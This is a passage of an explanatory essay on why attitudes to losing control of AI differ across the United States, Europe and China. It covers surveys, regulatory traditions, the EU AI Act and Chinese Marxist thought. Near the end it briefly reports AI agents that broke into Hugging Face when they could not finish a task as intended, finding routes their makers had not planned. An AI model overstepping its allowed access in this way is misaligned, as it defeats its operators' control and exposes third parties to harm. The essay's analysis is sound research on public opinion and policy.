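Culture seems to matter more when psychologists ask what relationship people want with AI. For *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people online. Each respondent read about one imagined system, such as an AI that manages a home or monitors endangered animals, and then described an ideal version. The first two rows of the table show group averages on a scale from 1 to 5, calculated from the overall averages and the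 differences between groups. The other rows show the share who chose each feature over its opposite.

| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of having control over AI | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Importance of feeling connected with AI | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Want AI to have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Want AI to have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
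| Want AI to interact with people on AI's terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Ge and colleagues expected this pattern because many European Americans see people as separate from their surroundings and acting on them, while many Chinese people see the two as influencing each other. The last row has the most striking result for the fear of losing control, since about half the Chinese respondents wanted a machine that most Americans would probably find alarming.

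The differences in the first row are smaller. Cultural group accounted for 5% of the variation in how important people considered control, compared with 17% for connection. Chinese respondents still rated control well above the middle of the scale. They were also almost nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and 70% of them were men, so culture may not explain the whole gap.

### Liking a machine and expecting it to obey

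None of these findings shows that Chinese or Japanese people think loss of control is unlikely. A person can enjoy a robot's company, or want it to have feelings, and still expect robots to become dangerous. The robots in most of these studies were also toys, teachers and companions, which could do little damage if they stopped obeying.

Animism could even make loss of control easier to believe. People who think that objects have spirits already accept that objects might want something, as the vengeful tools of Japanese folklore do. A scheming computer may seem absurd to someone who is certain that only humans have minds. Secular beliefs, such as the Marxist view of machines as tools, can also make the idea seem absurd.

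Culture might affect how likely people think loss of control is, or only how bad they think it would be. People who care less about being in charge of AI, as the Chinese respondents seem to, might find some loss of control less bad without thinking it any less likely. They would then worry less than Americans who gave the same odds.

A comparison of Germany and China shows how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart. Brauner and colleagues recruited 52 people in Germany and 60 in China, largely through friends and relatives, and asked each to rate 15 of 71 statements about AI ten years from now. The scores below run from −100 to +100.

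| | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all statements: how likely | +22 | +12 |
| Average of all statements: how risky | +18 | +4 |
| Average of all statements: how good or bad overall | −12 | +20 |
| "Can no longer be controlled by humans": how likely | 0 | −37 |
| "Can no longer be controlled by humans": how risky | +70 | +7 |

In the last two rows, the Chinese participants thought uncontrollable AI both less likely and far less risky than the Germans did, which fits the cultural explanation. But each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about a dozen people per country rated any one of them. Individual answers typically varied by about 60 points, so the difference between two groups of a dozen has a standard error of roughly 25. The 37-point gap in likelihood could easily be chance. The 64-point gap in risk is harder to dismiss, though with 71 statements a few large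 gaps will occur by chance. On another statement, that AI would be more intelligent than humans, the Chinese participants saw *more* risk than the Germans, by 40 to 15.

A 2022 study by Sindermann and colleagues measured acceptance and fear of AI separately in German and Chinese participants. The Chinese participants accepted AI more readily, but the researchers could not confirm any difference in fear. This fits the Pew and Ipsos polls, in which many people were both hopeful and worried.

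Affection for Astro Boy doesn't stop Japanese people from objecting to armed machines, whatever else it does to their opinions. The story of a machine uprising had only a modest influence on the Japanese respondents surveyed by Bode and colleagues, and 34% said that none of the survey's four stories had influenced their thinking. Yet the respondents were overwhelmingly critical of AI in weapons, often for pacifist reasons. In a 2020 Ipsos poll, 59% of Japanese people opposed autonomous weapons, close to the 55% of Americans who did.

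### Does fiction make people afraid?

People who watch more science fiction tend to be more afraid of AI, at least in the United States. Liang and Lee found this in a 2017 analysis of a national survey in which about a quarter of Americans reported a heightened fear of robots and AI. But this may be because anxious people choose frightening films, or because the same curiosity leads people both to science fiction and to news about AI. Only an experiment can show whether science fiction itself causes the fear, and there are few good ones.

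In a survey experiment published in 2018, Young and Carpenter asked Americans about autonomous weapons after reminding some of them of science fiction. People who had seen a greater number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to such weapons, but the reminder seemed to increase opposition only among heavy viewers. Fiction can also make people less uneasy. Mara and Appel (2015) had some museum visitors read a science fiction story about a humanoid robot before they met it, and these visitors found the robot less eerie than others did. Both experiments measured reactions within minutes, but the cultural explanation concerns stories people absorb over a lifetime, which researchers cannot assign at random.

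A study from Budapest looks more closely at how people use these stories. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students who were not studying science or technology, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

The students described bad futures easily, and many just mentioned *Terminator* or *The Matrix* and assumed that the interviewer would understand. Their good futures were much vaguer and often amounted to the present with better household gadgets. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without a prompt, including seven of the eight who said that it had not influenced them. One student felt influenced by *The Terminator* without ever having seen it.

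The films had less influence on what the students actually expected to happen. Only two of the 60 considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it was partly true but greatly exaggerated. They generally put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few reacted against the gloom and became more optimistic. Students in the second group, many of whom had used ChatGPT, relied less on films and more on their own experience.

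Vicsek and Pinter studied young, educated people in one city, and Hungary has no calmer tradition of robot stories for comparison. But they give a plausible explanation of how fiction could make a danger vivid without making it seem close. Someone who pictures a robot war when a pollster mentions AI may say they are frightened, and still vote as if nothing will happen for a century. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because the concerns sound like the plot of a film. Frightening fiction could then reduce concern in the countries that produce most of it.

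### Presidents who watched the film

A story can also influence policy without changing public opinion, if it reaches someone in power. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that then nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later he described the plot to advisers and members of Congress, and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether it could happen. A week later the general told him that the problem was "much worse than you think", according to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016). Fifteen months after seeing the film, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

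Kaplan's story is good evidence that a film can make a leader ask a question. But the directive dealt with people breaking into computers, which is misuse, and did not address the film's other danger, a machine that its operators cannot stop. Reagan's officials already knew that intruders could get into their systems, so they had an answer ready about that risk.

Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David in 2023. Its villain is an AI called the Entity, which has escaped its makers and causes a submarine to sink in the opening scene. That October he signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not been worried before the film, he "saw plenty more to worry about" afterwards. Biden had also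 seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, and his staff were negotiating safety commitments with AI companies before the film reached cinemas. The film probably strengthened a concern he already had.

Donald Trump comes from the same film culture as Reagan and Biden, but he calls the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. American stories about rebellious machines therefore cannot explain why Biden signed an AI safety order and Trump revoked it. They may still have affected how each president argued, since a sceptic in a country where *The Terminator* is well known can make almost any warning about runaway AI sound like a film script.

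## Precautionary and permissive traditions of regulation

A country's habits of regulation may affect its view of AI more than its films do, but they explain its laws much better than they explain how much it fears losing control. European governments have a reputation for restricting risky products before anyone has proved harm, and American governments for waiting until people get hurt, though these reputations are only partly deserved. To the extent that they are accurate, officials in Brussels should be more willing than officials in Washington to act on an uncertain warning about runaway AI.

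### Two rules for a small chance of catastrophe

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which governments adopted in 1992. It applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage and covers only cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, a later statement by environmentalists, is stricter because it covers harm of any size and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

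The philosopher Max More wrote a rule opposing the precautionary principle after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, an American group that wanted to improve the human condition through technology. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. More argued that governments should deal with known threats before hypothetical ones, count the benefits they lose by blocking a technology, and consider restrictions only if the harm is both significantly likely and severe.

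The sociologist Steve Fuller built a theory of the state on More's rule. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014), he wanted governments to encourage risk-taking by default, publicise the results and compensate anyone harmed. He compared humanity to a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably".

An invented case shows how the rules differ. Officials think a new technology would save 20,000 lives but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million people. The expected death toll is 10,000, so on average the technology would save more people than it kills. Delaying it for a year of testing would lead to 2,000 deaths, but the tests would have a 50% chance of catching the fatal flaw if there is one, which would save 5,000 lives on average.

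| Rule | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rio | Test first | The damage would be irreversible, and testing saves more lives than it costs |
| Wingspread | Keep it off the market | Even after a successful test, a risk of about 1 in 2,000 remains |
| More | Probably release it | Officials may not consider 1 in 1,000 a significant probability |
| Fuller | Release it, monitor it and compensate any victims | Risk-taking is the default |

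More's answer depends on what counts as "significant". If officials decide that a 1 in 1,000 risk is significant when ten million lives are at stake, his principle allows proportionate restrictions and could easily agree with the Rio Declaration on the test.

Fuller's answer depends on people surviving to pay and receive the compensation. Humanity could not recover from a bet on AI that ended in extinction. Small risks of this kind also add up, since a species that took a separate 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction every year would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Anyone who takes the comparison with a gambler seriously therefore has good reason to refuse such bets.

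All four decisions start from the same odds, so a European and an American official could be equally afraid of AI and still disagree about what to do. A regulatory tradition would change perceived risk only if it changed the odds officials assign to harm. This might happen if officials who always demand proof of harm come to treat an unproven danger as nonexistent.

### Has Europe really been more cautious?

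The political scientist David Vogel argues that Europe replaced the United States as the stricter regulator around 1990. *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard*, his summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, lists early American rules, including the world's strictest standards for approving new drugs in 1962 and the first stringent controls on car emissions in 1970. After 1990 the European Union moved ahead. It banned hormones in beef, required strict labelling of genetically modified food and tightened its rules on chemicals.

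Vogel gave three causes in The Regulatory Review. The European public became more worried about such risks than Americans were, and American politicians split along party lines over regulation while European ones did not. Procedures also diverged, as American agencies tried harder to avoid restricting safe products, whereas Europeans, after a series of policy failures, tried harder to avoid approving dangerous ones.

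Vogel relied on prominent cases, which may not be typical. To avoid this problem, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, compiled 2,878 risks from the research literature and drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers judged which side had the stricter rules. They scored a risk +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 for a tie.

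| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

The average score over the whole period was very close to zero. Europe moved slightly ahead after about 1990, but by 2004 its lead was still less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1.

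The method made a tie somewhat too likely, because the researchers scored Europe and the United States as equal on 12 risks for which they found no information. They also compared rules as written, without accounting for enforcement, and gave every risk the same weight. If Europe was stricter about major new technologies and the United States about minor hazards, the average would not show it. Vogel's prominent cases could then be a better guide to AI than the average.

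Europe is not stricter in every prominent case. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013), a reply to Vogel and his reviewers, noted that the United States had become more precautionary about mad cow disease, fine-particle air pollution, smoking and terrorism. Terrorism is the most useful comparison for AI, because the worst attacks are unlikely but could do enormous damage. George W. Bush's administration defended the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by arguing that it was too dangerous to wait for certain proof of a threat.

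Vogel and his critics agree that neither Europe nor the United States has a fixed attitude to risk. Vogel argues that their traditions reversed within a generation, while Hammitt and colleagues argue that there was never much difference on average. On either account, it would be wrong to assume that Europeans are cautious about AI because they have always been cautious.

### What counts as proof

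Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, observed in *Citizens at Risk* (2002) that citizens, experts and policymakers cannot agree on how severe the risks of technology are, even in closely similar Western societies. She attributes much of this disagreement to "civic epistemology", which she defines in *Civic Epistemologies* as the culturally specific ways in which publics expect the state to produce, test and use expert knowledge. The same expert report could therefore settle a question in one country and cause a dispute in another.

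Sheila Jasanoff's main comparison, in *Designs on Nature* (2005), covers biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany. Americans expect rival experts to contest each other's claims, often in court, and they put a lot of trust in numbers and formal analysis. The British rely more on respected individuals with a record of public service. Germans prefer committees that represent the main interests and reason their way to a common position.

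Some recent arguments about AI fit these descriptions. When Burnham read his advisers' letter aloud to a parliamentary committee, he was relying on the judgement of trusted public servants. Amodei's warning was treated as an interested party's claim, open to attack by opponents, which is a much more American response. These examples prove little, because matching cases are easy to find after the fact.

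Civic epistemology is also better at explaining what kind of evidence persuades a country than how worried the country ends up. A public that trusts official experts will be as alarmed as they are. To predict British concern, one would still need to know why Britain's experts reached a gloomy conclusion.

### The AI Act and permissionless innovation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and most other AI faces few new duties. According to the Center for American Progress' *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape*, the European approach reflects a concern for privacy, autonomy and freedom from discrimination. The Act also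 requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system, for example with a stop button, but this is a common safety feature of factory machines and need not reflect a fear of losing control of advanced AI.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. All developers of these models must document how the models work, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a model, the Act presumes it poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must test for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions problems of control, and the accompanying Code of Practice includes loss of control among the risks developers must assess.

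The parts of the EU's AI Act that most clearly reflect European fears of losing control were added late. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers wrote the rules on systemic risk after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A precautionary tradition may have made it easier to add the new rules, but it did not lead the Commission to anticipate the problem.

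In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay affected hiring software and AI in regulated products, while the duties for general-purpose models had already applied since August 2025. Seven weeks after the Omnibus took effect, von der Leyen called for a slowdown at the frontier. The delay is therefore much better evidence of the EU's worries over competitiveness than of how much it fears losing control.

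American policy owes more to "permissionless innovation", a phrase that the policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised in a 2014 book. He argued that people should be free to try out new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. This is close to More's principle. *A question of style?* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026) describes federal AI policy as piecemeal and voluntary.

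State policy in the United States is less permissive than federal policy. A 2025 law in California, home to most frontier AI companies, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which it defines to include a model evading its developer's control. The law addresses loss of control more explicitly than the list of high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act.

### What the public wants

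Regulators might be following national temperament. The usual measure is uncertainty avoidance, which the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede derived from surveys of IBM employees around 1970. If discomfort with uncertainty made people afraid of AI, the highest-scoring countries would be the most worried.

GlobeScan's figures for young adults do not support the theory that uncertainty avoidance causes fear. Japan scores 92 on Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index and France 86, but their young adults were among the least worried, while those in India (40) and the United States (46) were among the most worried. Excluding Kenya, which Hofstede did not score separately, the countries with high concern in GlobeScan's published results average about 47 on the index, and those with low concern average about 61. A dozen countries and one age group are too few to show the opposite, that uncertainty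 avoidance reduces fear.

Hofstede distinguished uncertainty avoidance from aversion to risk. A person who hates ambiguity may accept a familiar danger if there are clear rules about it. High scores for uncertainty avoidance could therefore help explain why some European countries want detailed laws on AI, but not how dangerous they think AI is.

The best evidence on what people want from regulation comes from an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals differed at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. In this design, called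 a conjoint experiment, the random variation lets researchers measure how much each feature affects people's choices.

A proposal aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation, equivalent to about 56% against 44%. This effect was roughly four times that of either other feature. The table also shows how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI needs regulation at all.

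| Country | Agreement that AI needs regulation | Preference for safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not statistically significant |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Among the strongest |
| United States | 5.40 | Among the strongest |
| Germany | 5.30 | Among the strongest |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Somewhat weaker |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Somewhat weaker |
| India | 4.77 | Modest |

Americans resemble Germans and Britons here, which is evidence against the idea that American policy is permissive because Americans like taking risks. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that, of the major regulatory models, the US model fits public preferences least well, even among Americans. Across the seven countries, people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did, though this comparison was not planned in advance. Officials mostly come from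 this group, so a permissive tradition could persist among them without wide public support.

Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, so it would be wrong to say that the Chinese public doesn't care about it. Their preference was statistically significant only without the weights that correct for the make-up of the sample.

The experiment also did not ask about loss of control. "People's safety against AI harms" could mean protection from unfair dismissal or wrongful arrest as well as from a runaway system. Researchers have barely studied public attitudes to more advanced AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that AGI was almost absent from the empirical ones.

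### Where the warnings came from

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe developed mostly in the United States, with important contributions from Britain. If a precautionary tradition made people fear losing control of AI, the argument should have developed mainly in continental Europe. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its earliest advocates, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he later moved to California. Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), worked at Oxford. European lawmakers began with concerns about rights and product safety.

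Both Yudkowsky and Bostrom took part in the Extropy Institute's email discussions in the 1990s. Much of the early argument that AI could cause a catastrophe therefore came from the same small circle of technology enthusiasts as the proactionary principle. Members of this circle expected technology to transform the world, and some concluded that technology could also destroy it. European regulators had less reason to worry about superintelligence if they did not expect anyone to build it.

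A defender of the regulatory explanation could reply that permissive countries need louder warnings because no agency checks products in advance, so worried people have to persuade the public and the companies. That is plausible, but it would make fear a result of permissive regulation, the opposite of the original claim. Permissive rules may also have helped attract the laboratories to California, and the laboratories attracted people who worried about their work. In that case, closeness to the frontier explains the warnings, and regulation matters only indirectly.

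Britain also does not fit the pattern. It has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet its prime minister is among the leaders most worried about losing control of advanced AI.

Regulatory tradition matters more once a government believes a warning. The EU was already drafting a law and could add duties on systemic risk to it, whereas Biden relied largely on voluntary commitments and an executive order. Trump could revoke that order on his own, but the EU needed a new law even to postpone its rules.

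## Chinese state ideology and technological progress

The Chinese Communist Party bases its technology policy on its own version of the Marxist theory of history. In this version, better technology moves a society forward, so a country that holds technology back damages its own future. Officials who believe this could easily treat warnings about runaway AI as a distraction. The theory helps explain why Beijing is so keen to use AI, but it explains less about how much Chinese leaders fear losing control of it, because they have also found reasons for caution in the theory.

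### Mills, factories and productive forces

Marx's theory, historical materialism, starts from how people produce what they need. In *Preface of A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, Marx (1859) distinguished "productive forces" from "relations of production". Productive forces include tools, machines and workers' skills. Relations of production are the arrangements for using them, mainly who owns what and who works for whom. Marx argued that each stage of the productive forces has relations that suit it. He thought that as the forces grow, the old relations become "fetters" on them, and a revolution eventually replaces those relations, along with much of the law and politics based on them.

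Suppose the law ties peasants to a lord's land. That works well enough while everyone farms by hand, but a factory owner with a steam engine needs workers who can leave their villages. The law now holds production back, and people who gain from factories will try to abolish it, so the political change follows from the technological one. Marx put this more bluntly in an earlier book, writing that the hand-mill gives you a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists.

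Many Marxists read Marx less literally and think class struggle matters at least as much as machinery. Mao Zedong was one of them, but in December 1978, two years after his death, the party replaced class struggle with economic construction as its central task. Earlier that year Deng Xiaoping, soon to become China's most powerful leader, had argued that science belongs among the productive forces because it improves machines and the skills of the people who run them. A decade later, in *Science and Technology Constitute A Primary Productive Force*, Deng (1988) pointed to Japan. He said the technological gap between the two countries was small in the 1950s, but then China closed its doors for twenty years while Japan became an economic power.

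Deng thought China could not stay socialist unless it opened up. Marx had expected socialism to grow out of rich industrial societies, but China's revolution took place in a poor farming society. Since 1987 the party's official answer has been that China is in the "primary stage of socialism" and must first build the productive forces that capitalism built elsewhere. Technological backwardness is therefore an ideological problem for the party as well as an economic one.

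Xi Jinping's new name for the idea is "new quality productive forces". According to Xinhua's *Xictionary* (2024), he first used the term in September 2023 on a tour of Heilongjiang, a north-eastern province. Four months later he told the Politburo, the party's top two dozen leaders, that productive forces are "the final cause of all social and political changes". In *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority*, Xi (2024) defines the new kind as advanced productivity that comes mainly from innovation. He also wants the relations of production to change to suit these forces, which in practice means reforming markets, research and education.

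### Adoption as a national target

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) focuses more on the use of AI. It begins with a promise of "revolutionary leaps for productive forces", and sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The initiative covers six fields, including scientific research, consumer goods and public administration.

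In *China's AI Strategy*, Rinehart (2025) argues that China is racing to spread AI through its economy while Americans worry about AGI and safety. This fits the "AI+" policy well, but a government can want AI in every factory and still think a much more capable system would be dangerous, just as it can promote electricity and worry about nuclear reactors.

The adoption targets could also make passive loss of control more likely. A country where 90% of people and firms use AI agents would probably hand more decisions to machines than one where 20% do, but under the "AI+" policy this would count as progress.

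### Can a tool rebel?

Some Chinese Marxist philosophers have a more direct reason for calm. They believe a machine cannot have aims of its own. Yuan Wei, of the School of Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, argues this in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (2021). He holds that "practice", meaning conscious and purposeful work that changes the world, distinguishes people from everything else. In his view, AI only carries out instructions, cannot invent anything outside the limits of its algorithms, and doesn't know what it is doing. The program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016 without knowing that it was playing. Yuan calls AI "machine 2.0" and concludes that it can never rule people.

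Two more recent articles reach similar conclusions about what AI is. Liu Weibing (2025), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Generate Ideology?*, denies that AI is conscious and traces its seemingly conscious behaviour to the combined labour of the people behind it. Liu Fangxi (2025), in *The Automatic Social Mechanical Brain*, writes that machine intelligence is still human intelligence in a social form. He considers it an idealist mistake to call AI a non-human force, a serious charge among Marxists, who believe that material life comes before ideas.

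Even if Yuan is right about consciousness, people could still lose control of AI. A virus can escape from a laboratory without having any purpose. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so because they could not finish a task in the intended way, which required no wish to rule anyone. They also found routes that their makers had not planned, which is hard to reconcile with Yuan's claim that AI stays within the limits people set for it.

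The labour theory of value, which holds that human labour is the only source of economic value, gives Marxists another reason to doubt that AI could match people. Wang Shuixing, of Jiangxi Normal University, warns in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence from Marx's Labour Theory of Value* (2021) that anyone who accepts that AI could completely replace human labour must reject the theory, and with it the foundation of classical Marxism. AGI would come close to replacing human labour, so a committed Marxist has a motive to doubt that AGI is possible, regardless of what AI laboratories report.

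Other Chinese philosophers disagree about machines. Han Shuifa (2019), in *Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledges that superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity, but he is optimistic because he expects people to improve their own intelligence too. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, argue that an AI could in principle have features of consciousness. Yang Qingfeng (2025), in an article on breaks in AI's development, describes AI's change from a tool into an agent and calls superintelligence a new "other". His article appeared in *Social Sciences in China*, one of the country's leading journals, so Chinese academics are evidently free to reject the view that AI is only a tool.

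Nobody seems to have shown that any of this work influences officials. The state's social science fund supported Yuan's research, but that doesn't mean officials read it.

### Who owns the machines

Marx blamed the misery of factory workers on the capitalist use of machinery rather than on machinery itself. Yuan applies this argument to AI. He expects AI under capitalism to put people out of work, widen inequality and make wars more destructive, and he thinks such wars are the real basis for the physicist Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end humanity. He writes that some risks remain under socialism, but that they are smaller, controllable and no threat to human survival. Liu Haijun's *The Civilising Role of Artificial Intelligence and the Paradox of Its Development* (2021) also argues that only public ownership can resolve the problems AI creates.

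Wang Shuixing is even more hopeful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the "New Confirmation" of Marx's Human Essence* (2022), he updates Marx's line about mills with an "intelligent mill" that will produce socialism and communism. He says AI will end capitalist wage labour and the class that lives off it, and that talk of the end of humanity goes against the facts. He adds that Chinese scholars who blindly follow Western ideas on the subject lack confidence.

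Someone persuaded by these arguments would worry much more about AI in American hands than in Chinese hands. That could partly explain why state-led accounts on Weibo publicised OpenAI's loss of control in the Hugging Face breach, although ordinary national rivalry explains it just as well.

The argument that private ownership makes AI dangerous also applies to China's best models, because the state doesn't own DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Alibaba. State ownership doesn't prevent accidents either, since the Soviet state owned the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

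Wang also reasons that people who can invent AI can invent institutions to govern it. This resembles Marx's claim in the 1859 preface that mankind "always sets itself only such tasks as it can solve". But Marx was writing about changes from one social order to another, and he gave no reason to expect engineers to learn how to control a machine before somebody builds it.

### The fear of falling behind

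Chinese schoolchildren learn how the Qing dynasty missed the industrial revolution and then lost wars to European countries and Japan. An essay in the magazine Asterisk traces the moral, "those who fall behind get beaten", to a remark by Stalin in 1931 that Mao later adapted. An official who has absorbed this lesson may see slow adoption of AI as riskier than fast adoption.

| | Adopt AI quickly | Adopt AI slowly |
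|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI disaster | 2% | 1% |
| Chance that the country falls dangerously behind | 5% | 15% |

If an AI disaster and falling behind would be equally bad, adopting AI quickly is the better choice, even though it doubles the chance of a disaster. The official should prefer slow adoption only if a disaster would be more than ten times as bad as falling behind.

Politics lessons in school can change what people believe. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues studied a set of politics textbooks that reached Chinese provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010. Students who had used the new books were more positive about how China is governed and more sceptical of free markets than students who had just missed them. Nobody has run a similar study on attitudes to AI, so it's unclear whether Marxist teaching makes people calmer about it.

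### Enthusiasm or adaptation?

The Asterisk essay offers a rival explanation for the Chinese public's calm. According to Stanford figures it cites, more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. The essay attributes much of this apparent enthusiasm to a fear of being left behind that people learned in the 1990s.

More than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, as China exposed its state enterprises to the market. The north-east suffered most. In Shenyang's Tiexi district, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off. Many lost more than a wage, because their work unit, or *danwei*, had also provided housing, medical care and schooling for their children. Meanwhile, people in the south-east were getting rich, and it became common to blame the unemployed for failing to adapt.

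The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush to join each new trend because they think they won't get another chance. The essay traces it through crazes for learning English and learning to code. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI. In 2026 people queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones, although the government had repeatedly warned about its security.

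Someone with this attitude could be frightened of AI and still tell a pollster that it is beneficial, in the way that learning English was beneficial. The essay cites results in which 95% of people were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs. Official ideology would have led people to expect good things from AI, whereas they would have learned from adapting that objecting is pointless.

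The essay relies on history and anecdotes, and no survey has connected the layoffs to opinions about AI. The young Chinese adults who seemed calm in GlobeScan's survey were mostly born around the time of the layoffs or later, so they would have had to pick up the attitude from their parents or from a competitive job market. A pollster could test the adaptation account by comparing families in the north-east with similar families elsewhere. If the account is right, people from families that lost work should be unusually quick to adopt AI and unusually worried about it.

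The two explanations also overlap, because the party justified the layoffs partly by describing economic change as inevitable. Jan Krikke, a former correspondent in Japan, argues for a third explanation in Asia Times. He calls China's attitude "less ideological than civilizational" because Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers saw intelligence as part of nature rather than as a rival to people. Neither his article nor the Asterisk essay gives direct evidence of how likely Chinese people think AI is to escape human control.

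### Marxist reasons for caution

Marx also had a concept close to loss of control. In what he called alienation, the things workers make come to have power over them. In 2020 the Chinese philosopher Sun Weiping described AI as a "new alienation", the view Wang Shuixing was attacking. Even the State Council's 2017 plan called for research into "robot alienation" as a problem that all countries share. In an article on Marx's "machine system", Wang Yaqi (2026) starts from the same theory of machinery as the optimists but stresses uncertainty and the need to guard against risks.

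Party leaders also have slogans that allow for caution. One is that officials should coordinate development and security. In the speech on new quality productive forces, Xi paired "high-quality development" with "high-standard security" (*anquan*, which also means safety). Another slogan is "bottom-line thinking", which means preparing for the worst case while working for the best. In a January 2019 speech on bottom-line thinking, Xi told senior officials to speed up legislation on AI, gene editing and driverless cars.

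The main policy documents on AI combine growth and caution in much the same way.

| Document or meeting | Growth | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, July 2017 | Lead the world by 2030 | Keep AI safe, reliable and controllable; study "robot alienation" |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Support AI as a strategic industry | Create a system for overseeing AI safety |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Concentrate on applications | Prepare for unprecedented risks |
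| "AI+" policy, August 2025 | More than 90% adoption by 2030 | Set up monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response |

The Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee, set economic policy for the following five years. Its decision dealt with AI safety in the part on national security, in the same paragraph as natural disasters, food and drugs, and biological threats. This gave AI safety a high political status, but the decision did not mention loss of control, and overseeing AI can include controlling what chatbots say. The Economist reported in August 2024 that a study guide for officials went further, telling them to abandon uninhibited growth that sacrifices safety and saying that AI would determine the fate of all mankind.

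The caution in the "AI+" policy is more limited. The State Council put security last among eight supporting measures, and the dangers it named there were opaque models, false answers and biased algorithms. Emergency response systems could still be useful if a model escaped human control, whether or not they were intended for that purpose.

Chinese leaders have sometimes put safety ahead of growth. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Beijing stopped approving new nuclear power plants for more than a year and a half. It then resumed, so the pause was a response to new evidence of danger rather than a change of ideology. Leaders could treat AI the same way if they became convinced of a specific threat.

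### What Marxism adds

Governments with no Marxist tradition have been just as devoted to growth. South Korea's fiercely anti-communist military rulers made rapid industrialisation the first task of the state. In Pew's 2025 survey, South Koreans were the least likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, at 16%. Officially Marxist Vietnam was among the most positive countries in the Public First poll, but so were Nigeria and India.

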